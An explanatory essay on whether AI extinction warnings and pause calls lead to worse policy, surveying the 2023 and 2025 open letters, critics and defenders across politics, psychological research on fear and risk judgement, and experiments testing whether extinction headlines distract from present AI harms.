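# Fear and AI policy: whether pause calls and extinction warnings lead to worse decisions

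## What does it mean to say that fear drives AI policy?

Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Some have called for a halt to work on the most powerful systems. Critics answer that these warnings lead to bad laws by frightening voters and lawmakers. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote that his statement had triggered "the most hostile setting for sound public policy: mass panic." Their article, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, appeared on 15 September in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect.

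Saying that fear drives AI policy connects a claim about how people feel to a claim about how governments decide. Whether it is right to connect them depends partly on what the people who gave the warnings wanted governments to do, and they did not all want the same thing.

### What the signers asked for

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest language model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The letter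 had 27,565 signatures by early May.

The signers said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute added in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that companies could go on selling their existing systems and that most research could continue. To define "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute suggested a limit on the computation used in a training run, as a rough proxy for the resulting system's capability. It conceded that the coordination it hoped for would take longer than six months. The request was narrow, but severe for the few companies it covered. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads the letter as a plain call for prior restraint on new frontier models, which seems right.

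The second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It says that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with other threats to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. It does not mention a pause, a limit on computation, a law, or who should act. Making the risk a priority could mean funding research on it, inspecting the companies that create it, or halting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement although he had criticised the earlier pause letter for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023).

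The extinction statement's comparison with nuclear war is also looser than many readers probably assumed. It lists AI among the dangers that deserve attention, but does not claim that AI is as likely to kill people as nuclear war is, or that the same remedies would work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, with a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, new institutions and as much effort as had gone into avoiding nuclear war. People who read only the headline saw a claim about the size of the danger that the signers had not put their names to.

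The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, came out on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It would lift the prohibition only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement has 71,390 signatures, according to its page, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

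This statement also calls for a pause, but the pause would end when certain conditions are met, whereas the 2023 letter set a minimum length. The statement gives no way to measure either scientific agreement or public support. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. His description holds if researchers can meet the conditions in a reasonable time, but otherwise the pause would be hard to distinguish from a ban.

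A critic who objects to "pause calls and extinction warnings" together is therefore objecting to requests with very different consequences. A halt to training costs the companies money and may deprive the public of some benefits, whereas declaring extinction risk a priority requires only attention at first.

### Fear, alarm and policy

Fear here means the emotion a person feels about a possible harm. Alarm is a public warning meant to make other people treat a danger as urgent. Policy is what a government or a company decides. Each can occur without the others, so they do not always form a sequence in which frightened people raise the alarm and officials respond by passing a law.

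Russell, for example, backs a pause on calm grounds. He signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. In support of the second, he argues that the developers themselves say their technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction, and that such a technology should need adequate safety measures before anyone builds it. A reader can accept or reject each step of this argument without feeling any particular emotion, though nobody can tell from the text what Russell himself feels.

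Altman is an example of the reverse, someone who expressed some fear but did not support a pause. In March 2023 he told ABC News that he was "a little bit scared of this", and the organisers of the pause letter cited the interview in a footnote as proof that the laboratories saw the risks. He did not sign the letter. The example is imperfect, since he ran the company whose model set the proposed limit and had more than one reason to dislike it.

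Alarm without fear is harder to document because doing so requires knowing people's motives. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in his newsletter The Batch, AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that a few entrepreneurs have played up the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, on the reasoning that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Ng named no entrepreneur, and he added that the motives behind any one person's actions are hard to guess.

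The distinction between fear and alarm makes some middle positions easier to state. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called anxiety about AI rational but condemned the alarm, describing the ten days of public conversation about AI that followed Coxon's posts as "absurd and irresponsible".

Whether the danger is real is a further question. People can fear something much more or much less than its danger warrants, so surveys of how people feel can't establish what AI will do.

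### Four claims and a rival

The charge that fear drives bad AI policy breaks down into four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

One meaning is that fear distorts judgement. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* argues that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers, suspend freedoms, and afterwards wonder how they let themselves be spooked. Psychologists can test whether fear has this effect by giving frightened and calm people the same information and comparing their judgements.

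Another claim is that warnings of extinction distort public opinion. Albergotti (2026) argued in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss real risks, such as the upheaval AI could bring to work and the economy. The Future of Life Institute had already rejected this trade-off in 2023, saying that addressing present harms and addressing future ones were not mutually exclusive. Researchers can investigate whether warnings distract people from other risks by showing a warning to some people but not others, then asking both groups what worries them.

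The claim that the favoured policies do harm is about their consequences. James A. Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that the many norms for responsible AI are at best unnecessary and at worst, once legislators turn them into law, will stifle economies and hurt poorer people more than elites. Testing this requires comparing what happens under a rule with what would have happened without it, which is difficult for any policy and especially for one that no government has yet tried.

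Lastly, critics claim that the warnings serve the people who issue them. Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity* that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something."

The charge that fear drives AI policy depends on the claims about judgement, opinion and policy together, so it is only as strong as the weakest of them. Warnings might frighten people without changing their views on regulation. Fear might also push a legislature into passing a rule that a calm legislature would have passed anyway. The claim about gain is separate, because people can profit from warning about a real danger, as fire-alarm sellers do.

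Lewis's claim that "exaggerated fear can lead to bad policy" applies to AI only if the fear exceeds the danger. Lewis thinks there is no danger, and calls the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact". In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI educator, likewise tells Mounk that the threat is "a made-up risk" and likens it to aliens landing, though he does not rule it out altogether. Someone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at one in ten can accept Lewis's claim and still deny that it applies to fear of AI.

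Defenders of alarm counter that without it, governments and companies do too little. Hendrycks said his center released the 2023 statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). He also pointed to pandemics, which few people thought about before COVID-19. The Future of Life Institute believed that companies would themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training larger models, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

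In November 2026, the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman published the most open defence of panic, *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026). He contrasts experts who say reasonable things and have been wrong about AI for a decade with experts who say wild things and have been right. That record is mostly about how fast AI would improve. It is a good reason to take the second group's next forecast of progress seriously, but a weaker reason to accept their forecasts of catastrophe, which nobody has been able to check against outcomes. It gives no support to the idea that people decide well in a panic.

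The critics' claims and the defenders' claim can both be true, since fear may cloud judgement that commercial pressure had already clouded in the other direction. Much of the dispute is about whether a false alarm (acting against a danger that was not there) or a missed warning (failing to act against one that was) is more likely, and which does more harm.

### Who holds which view

Critics of the AI warnings come from both the left and the right. Wimbish and Dayen, writing from the left, suspect that the big AI companies' finances explain the talk of a slowdown better than safety does. From the right, a columnist in Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) asked, "Why exactly are we letting fear waltz us into bad policy?" Another, in Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), accused the companies of "using fear to get the public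 on board", but allowed that the fears "may be sincere". *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the British magazine Prospect, criticises interviewers for assuming that the people who build AI know best what it will do. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender objects that the press ignores critical voices or treats them as mere scepticism. Critics can have financial interests too. The investor Peter Thiel was among the first to warn that fear would lead to harmful overregulation of AI, and New Humanist points out that he has money in several AI companies.

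The people who defend the warnings are just as mixed a group. They include the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on AI. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Fortune (2026) that it would be "insane" to let AI systems improve themselves and hand them control before anyone knows that they are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their makers intend. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both prominent on the American right, signed the 2025 statement, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

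Congress shows the same pattern. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal together sponsored a bill that would make developers hand over information about their most advanced models before release. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) reports this with evident dismay.

The critics agree that fear is producing bad policy but disagree about which policy is bad. Wimbish and Dayen object to letting the largest companies coordinate with one another, and want the government to use existing laws instead. The Townhall columnists object to audits, licences and mandatory tests, whose fixed costs large companies can absorb but start-ups cannot. The two camps could never determine whether fear had led to worse decisions if "worse" meant only that the speaker disliked them.

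### Two tests of a decision

A decision can be worse in its process or its result. The process is poor when decision-makers ignore the available evidence, don't compare their preferred option with any alternative (including doing nothing), or leave themselves no way to correct a mistake. The result is poor when people end up worse off than they would have been under another option available at the time.

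Luck can make a good decision turn out badly or a bad one turn out well. Suppose forecasters give a hurricane a one-in-five chance of hitting a town. Evacuating costs $1 million, and staying leads to $20 million in extra losses if the storm hits. The expected cost of staying is one fifth of $20 million, or $4 million, so a careful mayor evacuates. Four times in five the storm misses, and the mayor looks foolish for spending the money. A mayor who never reads forecasts and stays looks wise just as often. If a third mayor evacuates because of a bad dream and the storm does hit, the decision saves the town, even though a dream is a bad reason to evacuate.

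There are enough hurricanes for luck to average out, but AI policy has no comparable series of events. Most of the decisions that governments and companies have made since 2023 have not yet had time to show results. Even a decade without a catastrophe would not show whether precautions had worked or there had never been any danger. The same doubt applies to famine, overpopulation and peak oil, which Lewis lists among the panics that proved wrong. He himself says that the world reduced the risk of nuclear war by dismantling weapons.

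Outsiders can judge the process sooner. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to push through a bill that would have required AI companies to build in a kill switch. His fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it and said that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026). Paul was objecting to the haste, and his objection would stand whether or not a kill switch is a good idea. By the same standard, a Senate that blocks the bill and then studies nothing has also decided badly. To improve the process, Moran (2026) proposes in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress rebuild the in-house technology office it lost in 1995, so that lawmakers facing a frightening invention can consult their own advisers.

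## How does fear change the way people judge risks?

Psychologists were testing whether fear distorts judgement long before anyone applied the idea to AI. They have found several effects, some of which work in opposite directions. Nearly all the experiments deal with terrorism, disease, accidents or money, so any lesson for AI policy is an inference from other dangers.

### Dread and feeling

How risky people think something is depends only partly on how many people it kills. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked three groups of ordinary Americans and a group of experts to score the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. The team could find estimates of yearly deaths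 for 25 of the items. The experts' scores followed those estimates closely, but the other groups' scores followed them only moderately.

The team then had everyone rate the same items on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily. How much dread an item caused and how likely a mishap was to kill both tracked the lay scores closely. These two ratings, combined with people's own guesses about deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one, predicted the scores of two lay groups almost perfectly. Later work sorts such qualities into a dread factor, which includes lack of control and the potential for catastrophe, and an unknown factor, which covers dangers that are new, invisible or slow to show their harm. Uncontrollable AI would presumably score high on both.

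These are correlations, and people may dread a thing because they already think it dangerous. The experts' idea of risk was also not obviously better. An average of yearly deaths hides the difference between a steady toll and a rare disaster, and people can reasonably care about that difference. But respondents' guesses about the size of a disaster could be wildly high. More than a quarter of them expected at least 100,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, while the official safety study of the time put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths.

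Dread of this kind might change what people believe, but Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, proposed that fear can also change what people do without changing their beliefs. Standard theories of choice assume that people estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is, combine the two, and act on the result. Loewenstein and colleagues argued that worry and dread also depend on other things, such as how vividly someone can picture the outcome, and that when people's feelings conflict with their estimates, they often act on their feelings. For example, many people fear plane crashes that they know to be very unlikely but feel little about car accidents.

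In one of their examples, people were willing to pay more for travel insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance against death from all possible causes, which would include terrorism. In a new study, they asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, when the only alternative was a five-mile walk. On scales from 0 to 5, the students thought they would worry more than the average student (3.71 against 3.16) and would be more likely to get out (2.93 against 2.39). Students who saw a larger difference in worry between themselves and the average student also tended to see a larger difference in behaviour (a correlation of 0.58). Imagined choices are weak evidence about real ones, and in this case the more worried person also makes the better decision.

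### Fear and anger

A warning can make people angry as well as afraid, and the two emotions seem to affect judgement differently. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that frightened people see events as uncertain and beyond their control, while angry people see them as certain and controllable. In their studies, fearful people made pessimistic estimates and safe choices, but angry people made optimistic estimates and risky choices, much as happy people did.

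In November 2001, after the September attacks, Lerner's team tested this on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. The team assigned people at random to a fear or anger condition, and had used pilot tests to pick news clips that caused each emotion, according to the researchers' own account in Schneier (2008), *Security Perception*. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, reported that fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans for precautions, while anger lowered both. Lerner said in Carnegie Mellon's *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism* that brief reminders of media stories were enough to produce these effects.

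The clips moved estimates that were already far too high. Respondents put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20 percent, and the average American's at 48 percent, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). Even the lower figure would have required attacks that affected more than 50 million people. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, found that living within 100 miles of the site affected people's estimates of terror risks but not of routine ones such as other violent crime. The emotions that the attacks aroused affected judgements more widely, including those about catching the flu. That looks like plain error, since news about terrorism contains no information about flu.

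*Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (ScienceNOW, 2003) reported that people who were mainly angry rated the danger lower than frightened people did but supported tougher policies, which makes it harder to blame harsh measures on fear. *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, by Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, found that anger also led people to offer more explanations for the attacks than sadness did. A public that stopped fearing AI companies and became furious with them might want stricter laws than before.

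The contrast between fear and anger has only partly held up in replication. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies with 780 Americans online. It confirmed the contrast for optimism overall and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative events, such as extinction, or for risky choices. In a draft of the paper, the coefficients for optimism about negative events were −0.22 for fear and −0.20 for anger, so fearful and angry people were both less optimistic by about the same amount. The finding that fearful people expect worse therefore looks firmer than the finding that anger reassures. However, the replication measured how fearful or angry people usually are and did not try to frighten anyone.

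*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples with 9,544 participants. On average, fear went with higher estimates of risk and less risk taking, with a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation between people. Results differed widely between studies, and a few researchers have found that fear increases risk taking. The average gap between frightened and angry people was 0.20, smaller than the 0.29 gap between frightened people and those in a neutral mood. The opposite would be expected if anger lowers estimates of risk and increases risk taking, although only ten samples compared fear with anger.

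### When likelihood drops out

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that people under strong emotion attend to how bad an outcome would be and stop attending to how likely it is. In the experiment most often cited for this, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people the most they would pay to avoid a brief, painful electric shock and the most they would pay to avoid losing $20. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the shock, they would pay $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent, an increase of less than half for a danger 99 times as likely.

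Bodily reactions are consistent with this. In earlier experiments, researchers recorded volunteers' heart rate and skin conductance during a countdown to a possible electric shock. Volunteers expecting a stronger shock showed more arousal, but the stated probability of a shock made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people react to a mental picture of the outcome, which is the same at any probability.

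There is another possible explanation for the prices. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov pointed out in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010) that people can multiply $20 by a percentage, but a shock has no dollar value to multiply. They found that people are less sensitive to probability for non-monetary outcomes in general, so emotion may not be the only cause. Both explanations are a problem for judgements about extinction, which is vivid and has no price. Someone picturing the end of humanity may feel much the same about a 1 in 10 chance as about a 1 in 1,000 chance, although the difference should matter a great deal to a government.

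In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Sunstein described how people can also increase each other's fear of a danger. People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can recall examples. When someone voices a worry, listeners find examples easier to recall, and some repeat the worry. Later listeners take the number of worried people as evidence, without knowing that most of them heard it from each other. People with doubts keep quiet so as not to seem callous, and activists or companies with something to gain can deliberately encourage the process.

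*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which preceded Kuran and Sunstein's work, tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern. Kuran and Sunstein argued from case histories and ran no experiment, but good laboratory evidence supports one part of their argument, that repetition makes a claim more believable. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that students who rated the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, came to believe the repeated statements more. Repetition can equally spread the belief that a danger is imaginary, so an observer can't judge from a cascade whether the original worry was right.

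### An example with two threats

Suppose a government has $100 million a year to spend on two threats. A familiar one, such as house fires, kills 100 people every year. A dreaded one has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, which is also 100 expected deaths a year. If money is equally effective against both, a planner who counts only expected deaths spends $50 million on each. The table shows how each effect would change that split if the government divided the money according to people's concern. The effect sizes are invented, except for the 30 percent fall in concern, which comes from the shock experiment, where the price dropped from $10 to $7.

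| Effect | Assumption | Dreaded threat | Familiar threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Expected deaths decide | $50m | $50m |
| Dread | A dreaded death counts three times | $75m | $25m |
| Risk as feelings | Estimates stay equal, but worry about the dreaded threat is 1.5 times as strong | $60m | $40m |
| Fear | The estimated chance of disaster doubles | $67m | $33m |
| Anger | The estimated chance of disaster halves | $33m | $67m |
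| Cascade | Three rounds of repetition each raise the estimated chance by a quarter | $66m | $34m |
| Probability neglect | The real chance falls tenfold, but concern falls only 30 percent | $41m | $59m |

Probability neglect distorts spending more than its row in the table suggests. With the chance of disaster down to 1 in 100,000, the dreaded threat accounts for 10 expected deaths a year. The planner would now give it about $9 million, but it gets $41 million.

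The rows for fear and anger assume that emotion changes only the estimate for the dreaded threat. If fear also raises the estimate for house fires, as it did for flu in 2001, people would want a larger budget but might divide it the same way. Even a calm planner might have good reasons to spend more than half on the dreaded threat, because a million deaths at once could break hospitals, supply chains and governments in a way that 100 deaths a year for ten thousand years would not.

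### Too little feeling

Fischhoff writes that emotions "can empower us to act, but also paralyze us". People who feel too little also decide badly. *Risk as Analysis*, by Slovic and colleagues, describes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument that experience attaches good or bad feelings to people's images of outcomes, and that these feelings then guide their choices. Damasio and his colleagues tested this with a card game. Two decks paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that players lost money on them overall, while two others paid $50 a card and were safer. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex understood the game and wanted to win, but they kept returning to the $100 decks and often went bankrupt. Healthy players showed a skin response before a risky draw, but these patients did not.

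Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the fearless patients would have done better than the healthy players if the risky decks had been the more profitable ones. Brain damage may also have impaired the patients' foresight in some way unrelated to fear.

Ordinary people grow numb as the number of lives at stake rises. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people in 1997 to judge aid programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued the programme more highly when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. Suppose that, in the example above, concern grows only with the square root of the number of deaths in an event. A million deaths then cause 100 times as much concern as 100 deaths, not 10,000 times, and the dreaded threat receives about $1 million of the $100 million. Numbness can therefore outweigh dread, but nobody knows which is stronger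 when eight billion lives are at stake.

People also tend to fear slow, undramatic dangers less. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* explains that heart disease kills hundreds of thousands more people than sudden disasters such as plane crashes, but frightens people less because its victims die one at a time and in different places. Insurers struggle to sell flood cover even at heavily subsidised prices. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who want people to take AI risk more seriously, list its distance in time among the most common reasons for dismissing it. People who give this reason may be neglecting a distant danger, or they may honestly forecast that it is far off, and the only way to tell is to debate the forecast itself.

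Philosophers also ask whether fear suits its object. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000) that this question is separate from whether the emotion is useful or decent to feel. On this view, fear is fitting when the thing feared really is dangerous, and a person who stays unmoved by a real threat has missed something about it. Critics who dismiss a warning because it frightens people therefore haven't shown that anything is wrong with it. Fitting fear can still lead to a bad decision. Loewenstein and colleagues mention the driver who reacts to a skid by slamming on the brakes, which makes a real danger worse, instead of steering into the skid.

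### Warnings and remedies

People who use fear to persuade expect it to lead to the right action. Researchers have studied frightening messages, which they call fear appeals, since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. Some early results were discouraging. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach found that a very frightening talk on dental hygiene led people to avoid the subject afterwards. In 1966 Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts showed films about smoking and lung cancer to visitors at a state fair. The most frightening film made people less willing to have a chest X-ray, but those who saw it also cut down more on smoking.

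In 1992, Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain how people respond to frightening warnings. In her model, people first ask whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If not, they ignore the warning. If so, they ask whether the recommended remedy works and whether they can carry it out. If they answer yes to both, they act to control the danger. Otherwise, they control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the topic or deciding that someone is manipulating them. Aristotle had made a similar point in the *Rhetoric*, writing that fear makes people deliberate but that nobody deliberates about what is hopeless.

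The evidence supports only part of this. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), combined 127 papers covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average person who got the frightening message moved further than about 61 percent of the comparison group. Messages worked better when they told people that they could do something. They found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired, which counts against the prediction of denial. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, in *Threatening Communication* (2013), looked only at the few experiments that had varied both threat and remedy and had measured what people did. In those experiments, threat changed behaviour only when people believed in the remedy. The 2015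 analysis is far larger, but much of it measures what people say they think or intend.

By Witte's reasoning, the 2023 extinction statement and pause letter should have affected different readers differently, because the statement offered no remedy and only a few companies and governments could carry out the pause. A smoker frightened by a health warning can quit, but a citizen frightened about AI can at most write to a representative or join a campaign. Researchers have since tested AI warnings directly on the public, and those experiments are better evidence than analogies with warnings about dental hygiene.

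### From individuals to legislatures

Most people in these studies were judging dangers to themselves, alone and within minutes of feeling afraid, whereas legislators decide for others. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study by Amy Eisenberg, Jonathan Baron and Martin Seligman in which anxious people made more cautious choices for themselves, but not for a hypothetical other person. In another study, participants predicted that the average student would be less cautious than they were. If this carries over to politics, an anxious official may be less cautious on the public's behalf than on his own. This may not hold if he imagines his own children among the victims, because he is then no longer choosing only for strangers.

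Legislators also take longer to decide than people in experiments do. A bill that takes eight months to pass gives fear time to fade, unless new warnings or accidents renew it. Lerner's team got the same results when it retested part of its sample a year after the attacks, but it induced the emotions again, so the follow-up doesn't show that the original fear lasted. Committees, hearings and expert staff can catch a frightened member's mistake, or amplify it if everyone in the room has read the same headlines. Even a calm legislator may vote for a bad bill because frightened voters want it.

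There is little direct evidence on how fear affects officials' judgement, and no experiment seems to have randomly assigned legislators to be frightened before a vote. The closest work tests politicians on other errors of judgement. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave standard decision problems to politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and reported in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018) that they were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several familiar mistakes, including being swayed by how a choice was worded. The experiments varied the wording but not the politicians' emotions, so they don't measure the effect of fear. They do make it hard to assume that political experience protects people from it.

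## Does talk of extinction change what the public believes and wants?

Critics of extinction warnings assume that public attention is limited, so people who worry about a catastrophe that may never come will worry less about the harm AI already does. Survey researchers have tested this assumption on more than 10,000 people.

### The distraction claim

The 2023 pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors include Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell criticised the letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In a reply that DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute, published on 31 March, Mitchell and her co-authors wrote: "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized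 AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the letter ignored harms already under way, such as worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

The journal Nature's editors soon took the same view, calling fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, which disagrees with them. Albergotti repeated their criticism in September 2026.

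The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can be about individuals or institutions. Someone who reads about extinction may come to care less about biased software. A government may also move money and staff from present harms to future ones, even if its citizens' worries haven't changed. The British House of Lords was warning about governments when it said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports. Experiments on the public can test only the claim about individuals.

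### What extinction headlines did

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, they recruited 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

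The two political scientists divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate problems, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic and not in style.

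Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. They came to think this question mixed two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

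The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
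| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
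| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the last seven changes are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. If extinction talk crowded out concern about present harms, all seven should be negative. The one negative change is in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This could be a contrast effect, in which misinformation seems minor next to the end of humanity. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category. The published figures for that experiment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop is still possible, but of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

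Regardless of what they had read, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is odd because existential harms could include everyone's death. Perhaps a scale that stops at 10 can't capture the difference, or perhaps people become numb to very large losses, as they did in the refugee-camp study.

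The experiments are good but limited evidence against distraction in individuals. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, which is little exposure compared with weeks of news coverage. They could also rate every risk highly, whereas in real life attention to one risk can leave less for others. The researchers did ask some participants to rank risks, to sign a petition for responsible AI, and to say which AI policies they supported, but the article gives results only for the ratings. It therefore shows how the headlines affected people's beliefs, but not whether they changed what people wanted done about AI.

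*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but says they leave open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test whether this diversion happens, researchers would have to track budgets and staff time, and find out whether money spent on catastrophic risks would otherwise have gone to present harms.

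### An hour at Harvard

Longer exposure seems to move people too. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what people said before and after the event.

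In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies keep developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

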